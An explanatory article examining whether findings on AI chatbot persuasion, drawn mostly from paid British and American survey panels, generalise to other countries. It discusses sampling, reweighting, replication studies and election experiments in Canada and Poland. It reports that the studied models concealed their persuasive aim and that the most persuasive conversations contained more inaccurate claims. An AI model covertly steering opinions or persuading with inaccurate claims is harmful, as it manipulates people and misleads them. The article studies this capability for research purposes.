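# Do AI persuasion findings hold beyond English-speaking online survey panels?

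## What the experiments measure and who takes part

Research on AI persuasion measures how much an AI system can change what people think. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can argue a case in writing and answer objections. In a typical experiment, a model argues with volunteers about a topic such as immigration or a carbon target, and the researchers then measure how much the volunteers' opinions have moved. Opinions often move by several points on a scale from 0 to 100 after a conversation of about ten minutes.

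Most participants have been adults in the United States or Britain who are paid to answer online surveys in English. Exceptions include an election study in the United States, Canada and Poland. Working out whether a retired farmer in Poland or a student in Delhi would respond like a paid survey taker in Leeds takes both evidence and arithmetic, and it helps to know exactly what the experiments measure.

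### One experiment, step by step

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. To their knowledge, it was the largest investigation of AI persuasion at the time. Its three studies shared one design and ran between December 2024 and May 2025.

A participant learns from a consent form that she may talk to an AI, answers some questions about herself and passes a short writing test that screens out nonsense responses. She is then randomly assigned one issue, such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result. She answers three questions about it, each from 0 to 100: whether she supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences.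 The researchers reverse the second answer and average the three into a score from 0 to 100 points.

Participants were randomly assigned to groups. In the first study, three quarters talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and another 5% read a persuasive text of about 200 words that a model had written. The remaining 20% formed the comparison group. Most of them chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the rest read a non-political text. In the two later studies, the comparison group was 5% of participants, all of whom chatted with an AI about topics like cats, dogs or digital books.

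The persuading model had instructions to persuade participants of a given position, to strengthen their agreement if they already held it, and not to reveal its aim. It also used one of eight styles, such as telling stories or giving many facts. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, though their fee was fixed. Afterwards they answered the same three questions again.

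The persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion, at this second asking, between the people the AI tried to persuade and the comparison group. The researchers also adjust for the first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise. Subtracting each person's first rating from their second could also count changes unrelated to the AI, such as those that happen because people have had time to think or read the question more carefully. If the comparison group shifts for the same reasons, taking the difference between the groups removes those changes.

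The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the comparison group. In the first British study, conversations with the model GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, but by only about 3 points relative to people who had read GPT-4o's persuasive text. Some other experiments compare people who talked to an AI arguing for a position with people who talked to an AI arguing against it. If the two sides are equally persuasive, the measured difference is twice the effect of either conversation alone. People in one country may therefore appear twice as persuadable as people in another only because the studies used different comparison groups.

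Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, relative to participants who had no persuasive conversation. Among people who disagreed with the position at the start, the effect was 15.2 points. It was little more than 1 point for the smallest model, a version of the Chinese model Qwen, and nearly 12 for the best version of GPT-4o. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in initial training was associated with about 1.6 extra points. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that training were 3.5 points apart.

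Style also mattered, as models told to lead with facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points. The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the combination of model, training and style. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, but 30% of the factual claims in them were inaccurate, against 16% on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect.

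The numbers are precise because the samples were enormous. They also all come from one country, one language and one recruitment website.

### Where the participants come from

That website was Prolific, an online panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys for pay. Researchers post a study with a fee and conditions for taking part, and members who meet the conditions can take it. Pay in recent persuasion studies ranges from $12 an hour in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) to $16.50 in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), both with American participants. British participants in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) received about £12 an hour.

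Researchers have good practical reasons to recruit this way. A panel can supply thousands of people within weeks, and many of them at the same moment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used Prolific instead of undergraduates for the second reason, because some participants had to argue with another human in real time. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which Prolific's members gave better data than those of rival platforms.

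However, entry requirements and attention checks affect who ends up in the data. *Train Yourself as an LLM* recruited only English speakers living in the United States who had made at least ten earlier submissions on Prolific and had at least 85% of them approved. Of the 469 people who began, 156 failed a first attention check or did not finish, and 37 failed a second check. The analysis included 274 people. These filters are sensible for getting clean data, but together they select people who are practised at surveys, attentive and willing to finish a task. Such people may well read an AI's arguments more closely than most people would.

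Statisticians distinguish samples by how people get into them. People volunteer to join an ordinary online panel, then volunteer again for a particular study. The result is a convenience sample, which may not resemble the country's population. A quota sample also consists of volunteers, but the researchers admit them in proportions that match the population on a few traits such as age and sex. Two American experiments with nearly 3,700 adults came close to this, with participants who roughly matched census averages for age, gender and race, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). For a probability sample, researchers draw names at random from a list that covers the population, such as a list of postal addresses, and invite only those people. Many will decline, so the sample won't match the population perfectly either,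 but it can include people who would never think of joining a survey panel.

Research on AI persuasion relies heavily on convenience samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled the seven eligible studies that compared AI directly with human persuaders, which gave 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. All seven studies recruited from online convenience panels. Five used Prolific, one used Amazon's Mechanical Turk and one used Lucid. Most participants were American. One study supplied 8,411 of the 17,422 participants, nearly half.

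Hölbling and colleagues found no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The standardised difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09; 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The comparison group had a human persuader, so this figure is not a persuasion effect in the sense above, and a value near zero means that AI and people did about equally well. The variation between estimates is more relevant here. About three quarters of it was beyond what chance would produce, and the researchers looked for its sources in the model, the conversation format and the topic. They had no studies from outside online panels, so they could not test whether panel membership was also a source.

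The search behind the count of seven covered only papers in English, which favours English-speaking countries, and it ended on 22 May 2025. It also required each study to compare AI with humans, a rule that excluded many experiments and would have excluded the British ones too. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many persuasion experiments exist. It is a better guide to where researchers find their participants, because later work looks much the same. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis carried out by an AI system, includes studies of vaccine messages, smoking bans and assault-weapon bans with participants from Mechanical Turk, Prolific and CloudResearch. One study in it combined a university's participant pool with Prolific.

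The large new experiments also use panels. The four studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), run from October 2025 to May 2026, tested persuasion on 6,923 English speakers from Prolific. The researchers recruited as many people as the Prolific pool, their schedule and their budget allowed. The size of the pool seems to be becoming a limit. In the three British studies of 2025, 76,977 participations came from only 42,357 people.

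### When an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong answer

A sample can differ from the population in many ways and still give the right average, so none of this shows that the results are wrong. Simple algebra shows when the average will be right.

Divide people into groups, and suppose that the AI moves each group by some amount. The average effect is then the sum of each group's share times its effect. For group $g$, write $s_g$ for its share of the panel, $p_g$ for its share of the population and $e_g$ for the effect on its members. The error from studying the panel in place of the population is

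$$\text{panel effect} - \text{population effect} = \sum_g (s_g - p_g)\, e_g .$$

If the panel's shares match the population's, every bracket is zero and so is the error. The error is also zero if the AI moves every group by the same amount, because that amount then multiplies the sum of the share differences, which is zero since each set of shares adds up to 100%. A panel with too many graduates therefore causes no error unless graduates are easier or harder to persuade than other people. Error arises when the panel's mix differs from the population's on a moderator, which is a trait that the effect depends on.

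Suppose that heavy users of AI chatbots are twice as common on a panel as in the country, and that they are easier to persuade than other people.

| Group (invented figures) | Effect in points | Share of panel | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 12 | 60% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 8 | 40% | 70% |

The average effect in the panel is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4 points. In the population, it would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 8 = 9.2 points. The panel overstates the effect by 1.2 points, which is the difference in shares (30 percentage points) times the difference in effects (4 points).

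That error is smaller than one might expect from such a skewed panel. With the same shares, the error would reach 5 points only if the AI's effect on the two groups differed by nearly 17 points. It is also hard to know in advance whether the panel will overstate or understate the effect. If heavy users were harder to persuade, moving 8 points while everyone else moved 12, the average would be 9.6 points in the panel and 10.8 in the population, and the experiments would understate AI's persuasive effect.

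The standard remedy is to reweight the participants. In the example, each heavy user would count as half a person and everyone else as one and three quarters, which restores the population's 30 to 70 split and gives the right answer, 9.2. But researchers can do this only if they know which participants are heavy users and how common heavy users are in the population. Suppose they know only each participant's age, sex and education, and heavy users make up 60% of the panel within every combination of the three. Weighting by those traits will then leave the estimate at 10.4. If heavy use is more common among young people, weighting by age will remove only the part of the error that age accounts for.

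Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their main comparison of models to the 2021 UK census by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. This is reassuring about those three traits, but much less so about habits and attitudes that vary among people of the same age and schooling. The researchers did ask participants how far they trusted AI, but the census was taken before ChatGPT's release and is very unlikely to include a population figure for that trust to weight by.

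Reweighting also can't account for a group that is missing from the panel altogether, such as people who don't go online, because there is no measured effect to multiply by the group's share. And it assumes that members of a group respond alike whether or not they joined the panel. A heavy AI user who fills in surveys for pay may react differently from one who never would, because they may differ in the unmeasured trait that led the first to sign up.

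### Direction, size and ranking

The claim that the results hold elsewhere can mean several things, and some are much easier to establish than others. The least demanding version is that an AI that argues for a position also moves people towards it in other populations. The effect on a population is a weighted average of the effects on its groups, so it can be negative only if some group moves away from the position. With the invented shares above, and heavy users moving 12 points towards the position, everyone else would have to move more than 5 points away from it to make the population's average negative. A skewed panel alone therefore won't reverse the direction, because large numbers of people would have to move away from the position the AI argues for.

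The size of the effect is less likely to hold, because it changes whenever the panel over- or under-represents a trait that moderates the effect. Differences in size are also hard to detect. The second British study estimated an effect of 11.4 points for one model, GPT-4.5 without extra training in persuasion, with a 95% interval from about 10.1 to 12.8. If researchers in another country ran an equally precise study, the two estimates would have to differ by about 1.9 points to stand out from chance, because the uncertainty of a difference between two independent estimates is about 1.4 times that of each one. The gap of 1.2 points in the invented example would usually go undetected. A finding of "no significant difference" from a study with a few hundred people per country is therefore weak evidence that the effects are the same size.

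A separate question is whether the methods that work best on the panel also work best elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that their absolute figures may not carry over, but they expect the relative ones to. They cite earlier research in which the effects of various treatments on crowd-workers correlated strongly with the effects on nationally representative samples. If every effect were half as large outside the panel, the correlation would be perfect and the ranking of methods would stay the same, but every estimate of size would be wrong by a factor of two. The research they cite dates from 2015 and 2019, however, well before anyone tested these chatbots, and comparing crowd-workers with a nationally representative sample doesn't show whether the ranking holds in another country.

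The ranking of persuasion strategies can also differ between a panel and the population if groups differ in what persuades them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long list of facts moves heavy AI users 14 points and everyone else 6, while stories move both groups 9. On a panel with 60% heavy users, facts would move people 10.8 points on average, more than stories. In a population with 30%, they would move people 8.4 points, less than stories. There is some evidence against so strong a pattern, at least in Britain. If people differed much in which arguments moved them, tailoring a model's arguments to each person should have made them much more persuasive, but it added only 0.4 points. This result doesn't show whether some people are easier to persuade than others whatever the argument, and the size of the effect depends on that. It also covers only people who were on the panel.

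### Levels and effects

To compare how persuasive an AI is in two countries, researchers need a comparison group in each. Suppose that after talking to an AI, 40% of participants in one country sign a petition, and 20% do in another. If 35% of the comparison group signed in the first country and 5% in the second, the AI raised signing by 5 percentage points in the first and by 15 in the second. The AI was therefore more persuasive in the second country, even though a smaller share of participants signed there. The gap between 40% and 20% is a level difference, a difference in how often something happens, whether or not the AI caused it. To find the difference in persuasion effect, researchers have to subtract the comparison group's rate within each country before they compare the countries.

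People's starting opinions and how far they move are separate quantities, but they may be related. In the British experiments, people who began by disagreeing moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall. Part of the reason may be that they had more room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the ten issues for their first set of conversations partly because public support for them was moderate, so that ratings would not bunch at either end of the scale. An issue that divides the British evenly may have nearly everyone on one side in another country. The same AI using the same arguments could then have a larger effect where more people start out opposed, even if the two publics are equally open to persuasion.

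## Three views of how far the results extend

Panel members differ from the general public, and Britain differs from India. The disagreement is over whether such differences change the persuasion effect enough to matter. One view is that the results largely carry over to other populations because most people respond similarly to the same message. A second is that the results are specific to the places where researchers ran the experiments, chiefly the United States and Britain. A third is that they depend on the online panel, whose members may be unusual even in their own countries. The effect could also depend on both the country and the panel.

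### The results carry over

The case for this view starts from the algebra above, which shows that a skewed sample gives the wrong average effect only if it is skewed on a moderator. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts or questions and compare their answers. Political scientists have repeatedly run the same survey experiment on paid volunteers and on probability samples, and the effects have mostly matched, so strong moderators seem to be rare. The case also assumes that a conversation with an AI is the same general kind of persuasion. If it is, its effects should match across samples too.

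Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, repeated 12 experiments that other researchers had first run on probability samples, most of them national. He ran them again in 2015 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, where Americans earned a dollar for five to ten minutes. The topics included gun control, immigration and free trade, and most of the experiments tried to change people's political opinions. They typically moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. (If the standard deviation of answers on a 0 to 100 scale were 25, that would be 5 points.)

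The 12 experiments gave 40 effects to compare. The correlation between the original effects and those on Mechanical Turk was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original experiments, 18 were significant again, all in the same direction. Coppock also gives a correlation of 0.75 for 20 experiments that Mullinix and colleagues repeated in a 2015 study. The exception he cites is a 2014 study by Krupnikov and Levine, who chose messages that they expected to affect some groups more than others. There the correlation between Mechanical Turk and a sample from the polling firm YouGov was only 0.41, as one would expect if moderators make samples disagree.

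A high correlation could arise because people all respond alike, or because they respond differently but the panel's mix of people happens to balance out. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They used 27 pairs of experiments from the two replication projects, so their paper reanalyzes the same evidence and shouldn't count as independent support. It covers 69,599 observations, not the published total of 101,745, which counted many people more than once (*Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*).

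Coppock and colleagues divided participants into 16 groups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, and compared each group's effect in the original experiment with the same group's effect on Mechanical Turk. The two effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), three times the rate expected from chance alone, but they were never both significant and opposite in direction. The researchers also compared the groups within each experiment. If the panel's mix of people merely happened to balance out, the groups that moved most in the original should also have moved most on Mechanical Turk, but mostly they did not. The groups' effects clustered around the experiment's average, and the small differences between them rarely recurred. Coppock and colleagues concluded that people respond much alike, and that readers should be more suspicious of any claim that a message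 works better on one group than another.

Research on political advertising supports the same view. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) concluded from 59 experiments that political advertisements have small effects whatever the context, message, sender or receiver. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight errors in the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.

There is also an argument specific to AI. In the British experiments, models told to lead with facts were more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, and giving models information about the individual helped very little. This suggests that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. People who learn the same relevant fact usually revise their opinions in the same direction, so supplying information should persuade most people.

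A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that what a person already knows about an issue is worth $k$ pieces of evidence and has brought her to an opinion $b$ on the 0 to 100 scale. An AI gives her $n$ new pieces that point to a higher opinion $m$. If she gives every piece equal weight, her opinion moves by

$$\text{shift} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,(m-b).$$

If $b = 40$, $m = 80$ and $n = 10$, someone whose knowledge is worth 30 pieces of evidence moves 10 points, and someone whose knowledge is worth 90 moves only 4. Both move towards the AI's position, as would anyone with a positive $k$. The information argument is therefore a good reason to expect effects in the same direction everywhere, but a weak reason to expect them to be the same size.

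The best reply to this case is that its experiments mostly used short texts. Participants who read a paragraph about gun control in 2015 didn't need an opinion about the technology that produced it. Chatbot conversations involve a machine that some people rely on daily and others distrust, and they last long enough for those attitudes to affect whether people engage. If attitudes to AI moderate the effect, experiments without AI could not have revealed it. Coppock and colleagues are clear about this limit. They tested only what happens when the people change, keeping the messages, questions and setting the same, and drew all their participants from US residents online.

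A high correlation also doesn't show that effects are the same size. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021) report in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the median effect on Mechanical Turk in Coppock's 12 experiments was 66% of the original. Some of the shortfall may arise because journals favour striking results, so published effects tend to be too large. The larger set of 27 pairs suggests the opposite. For 15 of the 16 groups, a one-unit difference between two effects on Mechanical Turk corresponded to a smaller difference, as low as 0.71 units, between the original effects, though most of those estimates were also compatible with perfect agreement. This research therefore doesn't establish whether paid volunteers respond more or less strongly than a random sample.

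The tests for variation between people were also weaker than they first appeared. Coppock compared the whole spread of answers with and without the message, which can show that effects vary even if nobody measured the trait responsible. On Mechanical Turk, 8 of 40 comparisons showed such variation. He originally estimated that the tests had about a 60% chance of detecting effects that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about an 80% chance if the standard deviation was 0.2. A later *Errata* corrects these figures to about 10% and about 60%.

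These are large amounts of variation compared with an average effect of 0.2. Suppose that effects in the public vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, entirely because of one trait that increases the effect, and that panel members average one standard deviation above the public on that trait. The average effect on the panel would be 0.3, which overstates the public's by half, and Coppock's test would probably have missed this variation.

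Peyton and colleagues tested whether older results would hold during an emergency. Between March and July 2020, they repeated 12 earlier experiments 33 times on quota samples of about 1,000 Americans a week, recruited through Lucid, a marketplace where researchers buy survey responses. By their criteria, ten experiments replicated, one on the use of nuclear weapons partially replicated, and one on misperceptions about foreign aid failed to replicate. The effects that kept their direction were on average 73% as large as before.

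That average overstates how well persuasion effects held up. It covers 65 effects, but 41 come from a single experiment that measured which kinds of immigrants people prefer, and these averaged 87% of their earlier size. The other 24 averaged 48%, according to *Errata for Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022)*, and 11 of them were significantly smaller than before, according to Peyton, Huber and Coppock's corrigendum (2022). Both averages leave out the four effects that changed direction.

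The failure about foreign aid resembles an earlier exception. Coppock and McClellan (2019) found that experiments on Lucid matched American benchmarks well, except for attempts to dispel the rumour that the Affordable Care Act would create "death panels". Both exceptions involve false beliefs, which is some evidence against the claim that information works on nearly everyone. But corrections of fake news did replicate in 2020, with a smaller effect than before for all six stories.

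### The results depend on the place

The classic case for this view is a psychology paper, *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009), which argues that most of what researchers know about the human mind comes from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Researchers nonetheless wrote about "people" in general, and rarely justified generalising from these samples.

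Henrich and colleagues accept that generalizing from one population to others can be reasonable if researchers have evidence that a trait varies little across populations, or if their participants sit near the middle of the human range, so that their average is roughly right. But they argue that Western participants are often outliers. One example is a study that tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. If something as basic as judging the length of a line varies this much, they say, researchers can't assume that more complicated responses are universal.

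Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share a great deal, but they argue that nobody can tell from studying one population which findings hold across populations. Their objection applies well to AI persuasion research, because most of its participants are American or British.

The evidence in the review bears only indirectly on persuasion, though. It covers fields such as perception, fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, and some of its comparisons are of average levels of a behaviour. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers in industrialised societies typically offer between 40% and 50%. People in a society with lower offers could still respond just as strongly to an argument for generosity. Coppock likewise argues that a panel sample can start with unusual opinions and still give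 an accurate estimate of an effect.

*Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* (Baumard and Sperber, 2010) offers another reply. It agrees that psychology's narrow samples do harm, but suggests that results in economic games may vary because people interpret the situation differently, without any deep psychological difference between them. A chatbot in a survey could be just as ambiguous. Participants in one country might take it for a neutral reference service, and participants in another for a salesman or a test of their loyalty. The measured effects would then differ, but the gap might disappear once people used the same chatbot in a familiar app.

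One more specific reason to expect AI persuasion to vary between countries is prior knowledge. In the model above, the same ten pieces of evidence moved a well-informed person much less than a poorly informed one. Voters who have heard both sides of an argument for years may therefore move less than voters who are new to the issue. This makes knowledge of the particular issue more important than general education, so how easily a country's public is persuaded could differ by topic.

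Strong party ties could work in a similar way. Someone who identifies closely with a party may treat its position as evidence, or discount arguments that favour the other side. An AI would then change opinions less in countries where most voters have firm party loyalties, at least on questions that divide the parties. Those loyalties might make little difference on a technical issue where the parties have no clear position.

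Trust in AI matters if people discount what a machine tells them. Suppose a person gives each of the AI's ten pieces of evidence half the usual weight. The ten pieces then count as five, and the person moves 5.7 points instead of 10. Weaker language skills in the model could have the same effect. If it makes only five usable arguments in Polish where it would make ten in English, a Polish speaker who trusts it completely will also move 5.7 points. A researcher who measures only opinions can't tell these cases apart. Better training in Polish would remove the gap caused by weak language skills but might do nothing about the one caused by distrust.

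It therefore helps to separate four ways in which two experiments can differ: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the setting. Coppock and colleagues use this framework, which Peyton and colleagues trace to a 1982 book by Cronbach and Shapiro.

| What differs | Example in AI persuasion | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| People | One public knows more about the issue | Measure that knowledge in both samples and reweight |
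| Treatment | The model argues less well in one language | Randomly assign bilingual people to a language |
| Outcome | A question about "support" changes meaning in translation | Ask several questions, and record behaviour too |
| Setting | One country is in the middle of an election | Repeat the experiment at other times and places |

Reweighting addresses only the first row, and only for traits that researchers have measured. Researchers cannot use it to determine how a British participant would have responded in Polish or during a Polish election.

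Finding that the effect varies with a trait doesn't show that the trait is the cause, either. As EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* explains, the trait may merely accompany an unmeasured cause. If an AI more easily persuades people who trust AI, the reason could be that they are younger or know less about politics. Researchers can test this by varying the suspected moderator at random, for instance by showing some participants evidence that the chatbot is reliable before the conversation starts.

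Those who think the results carry over have a good answer to the objection that people in other countries may respond differently. Coppock and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives in the United States mostly responded alike to the same text, as did people under 40 and people over 60, even though these groups disagree about a great deal. If such differences barely matter within a country, the differences between Canada and Poland may not matter much more.

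The counter-argument is that Americans of every kind have some things in common, including a party system and, for most, a language. Researchers can't tell whether a factor moderates persuasion if it is the same for every participant, however many groups they compare. Similar results across American groups are therefore decent evidence about countries that differ from the United States mainly in their mix of people, but poor evidence about countries with different parties or languages.

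### The results depend on the panel

On this view, the main problem is that being on a survey panel is unusual, which even a perfect comparison of countries would not address. People who hold this view can disagree about whether panel studies overstate or understate how persuasive AI is.

One reason panels may overstate the effect is that their members are paid to take in the arguments. In the British experiments, they also talked with the chatbot for much longer than they had to. People outside a study can ignore the chatbot or close the window. If half the public did that and the other half moved by 9.4 points, the average effect on the public would be 4.7 points.

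Peyton and colleagues give some evidence that attention matters this much. One of the experiments they repeated tested a message about trust in government, and included a question before the message to check whether people were reading carefully. The message had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations among those who passed the check, compared with 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, among those who failed. The gap was similar between people who answered on a computer or tablet (0.52) and people on a phone (−0.04). This doesn't prove that inattention caused the difference, because attentive people may also differ in other ways, but inattention is a plausible reason why so many effects shrank in 2020.

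The same evidence shows that attention varies widely between panels. When Peyton asked the same attention question on Mechanical Turk in 2017, for the original trust experiments, 87% of participants passed it, compared with 19% on Lucid in May 2020. An AI experiment with strict entry requirements may overstate how much AI would persuade the public because its participants read so carefully, while the same experiment on an inattentive panel could understate it.

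The other reason to expect panels to overstate the effect is that their members may be at ease with AI. People who sign up for online work probably use chatbots more than the average citizen, and they may find it natural to take information from one. But heavy users may also have seen more of a chatbot's mistakes and so discount what it tells them. The argument holds only if experience with AI makes people trust it more, or at least makes them more willing to engage with it.

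One view is that panels understate the effect because their members have so much experience with surveys. Coppock notes that workers on Mechanical Turk often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week, which led critics to worry that they had become unusually savvy. They may recognise a persuasion experiment within a few lines. Hölbling and colleagues describe the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory that people react differently to a message once they realise somebody is trying to persuade them. For instance, followers who know that an influencer was paid to recommend a product may start to question the recommendation. If panel members are similarly wary, the same AI could have a larger effect on people who don't suspect anything.

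This argument has two problems. First, Hölbling and colleagues add that recognising an attempt at persuasion often makes people examine the arguments more carefully. That should help an AI whose arguments are good, or at least look good, so wariness need not reduce the effect. Second, critics also worry that practised participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. This "demand effect" would make the measured effect too large. So even if panel members are as practised as critics believe, their results aren't necessarily too small.

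The main reply to both branches is that results from Mechanical Turk closely match those from probability samples. For three of his experiments, Coppock also recruited a fresh probability sample in 2015. The ten effects measured in the fresh samples had a correlation of 0.96 with those on Mechanical Turk and 0.85 with those in the original probability samples. With so few effects, the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that paid volunteers differed from the probability samples more than those samples differed from each other.

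This reply is weaker than it looks, because most of the probability samples were panels too. The research firm GfK picked households at random from phone numbers or addresses, gave internet access to those without it, and then drew participants for particular studies from the resulting pool. Comparing that pool with Mechanical Turk shows what happens when people volunteer for a panel, but not what happens when they have never joined one. In *Generalizing Experimental Results*, Hartman and Jessee make the related objection that such comparisons leave out people who don't respond to surveys at all, so even the best samples could give biased estimates for the population. This group is large, since Coppock mentions response rates of about 9% for American telephone surveys.

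### What each view predicts

If the results carry over, the same AI, tested on the same issues and with the same kind of comparison group, should have similar persuasion effects on panels in several countries. A reasonable margin might be a quarter of the average effect, or a little over 2 points if the average is as large as in Britain. Wider gaps would contradict this view unless chance and differences in starting opinions could explain them. Effects that stayed within the margin in countries with very different levels of party loyalty and trust in AI would contradict the view that place matters. Neither result would show much about whether the findings hold beyond survey panels, because panel members in Poland or India also signed up to answer surveys.

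Checking whether methods rank in the same order across countries is a less demanding test than comparing effect sizes. People who think the results carry over should expect factual arguments to persuade more than storytelling, as they did in Britain, even in most countries where the effects are smaller. If the order often reversed, neither the effect sizes nor the advice that campaigners or regulators might draw from the findings would apply elsewhere.

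If AI's persuasive effects differ between countries partly because trust in AI differs, people who distrust AI should change their views less than compatriots who trust it, and countries with more distrust should show smaller effects. Equal effects at every level of trust would rule this explanation out. To test whether language matters, researchers could randomly assign bilingual people to talk with the AI in one language or the other. The two groups would be the same on average, so a smaller effect in one language would support the language explanation, and a precise estimate of no difference would count against it.

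To find out whether the panel matters, researchers need to compare its members with randomly selected people from the same country who seldom take surveys. A larger effect among panel members would suggest that they are unusually attentive or at ease with AI, and a smaller one would suggest that they are wary. Equal effects would be harder to interpret, since the two errors could cancel out. Comparing panel members with one another can help. If ease with AI inflates the results, the effect should grow with AI experience, and if wariness depresses them, it should shrink with survey experience. No change with either kind of experience would contradict the corresponding explanation.

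The effect of paying people for their attention may have little to do with who they are, so it needs a different test. Researchers could offer the same conversation to two randomly chosen groups, pay only one group to finish it, and later measure everyone's opinion, including people who left early. If payment inflates the persuasive effect, the average effect across the whole unpaid group should be clearly smaller.

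## The election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland

To compare AI's persuasiveness across countries, researchers need to give people in each much the same task. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that came close to this during three national elections. Chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections. A fourth experiment, with 501 people, was about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. The chatbots changed minds in all four experiments, but the persuasion effect was about three and a half times as large in Canada and Poland as in the American presidential race.

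### One design in three elections

In the American experiment, participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). They also rated how likely they were to vote and named the candidate they would choose if the election were that day. Each participant then picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and wrote why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it.

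The researchers passed these answers to a chatbot and instructed it to make the participant lean towards either Harris or Trump, chosen at random. They also told it to be polite, stick to facts and respond to the participant's concerns. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, and the participant then answered the main questions again. The researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral, and revealed its aim only at the end. People may be more guarded with a chatbot if they know a campaign runs it.

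Everyone in the three election experiments talked with an AI that argued for one of two candidates. The experiments compared these two groups with each other, which gives an effect roughly twice as large as a comparison with a neutral control group would. The Massachusetts experiment was the only one in which some participants had a non-political chat, with an AI that argued that cats are better than dogs.

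The Americans in the presidential experiment came from two online panels, 1,169 from Prolific and 1,137 from CloudResearch Connect. The supplement doesn't break down participants by panel for the other experiments, but the researchers describe their sources in general as panels often used in the field. The Polish conversations were in Polish, and the published examples from Canada are in English.

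These samples did not match the electorates. In Canada, 61% of participants leaned towards the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, and 39% towards the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, but their parties finished within three percentage points of each other. In Poland, 56% preferred Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, who narrowly lost to Karol Nawrocki. By the algebra set out earlier, this skew matters only if the effect differs between the two camps. The estimated differences were small and compatible with zero in both countries, so reweighting the samples to the election results would barely change the averages.

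### Effects on preferences and votes

The estimates below come from the standard version of the chatbot in each country. The comparison group is people who talked to an AI arguing for the other candidate.

| Election | Persuasion effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

If the two opposing AIs were equally persuasive, a single conversation moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. The changes from before to after the conversation are consistent with these estimates. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney or 5.2 towards Poilievre, depending on which candidate their AI supported, and in Poland both AIs moved people by 5.2 points. The 5-point effects in Canada and Poland are only a little over half the 9.4 points that Hackenburg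 and colleagues found for policy issues in Britain, when they compared persuaded participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the American effect differs from the other two. The difference between the Canadian and American effects is 7.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5 to 9.8, and the difference between Poland and the United States is about as large. The Canadian and Polish averages are similar, but the interval for the difference between them runs from about −4 to +4 points, so one effect could be considerably larger than the other.

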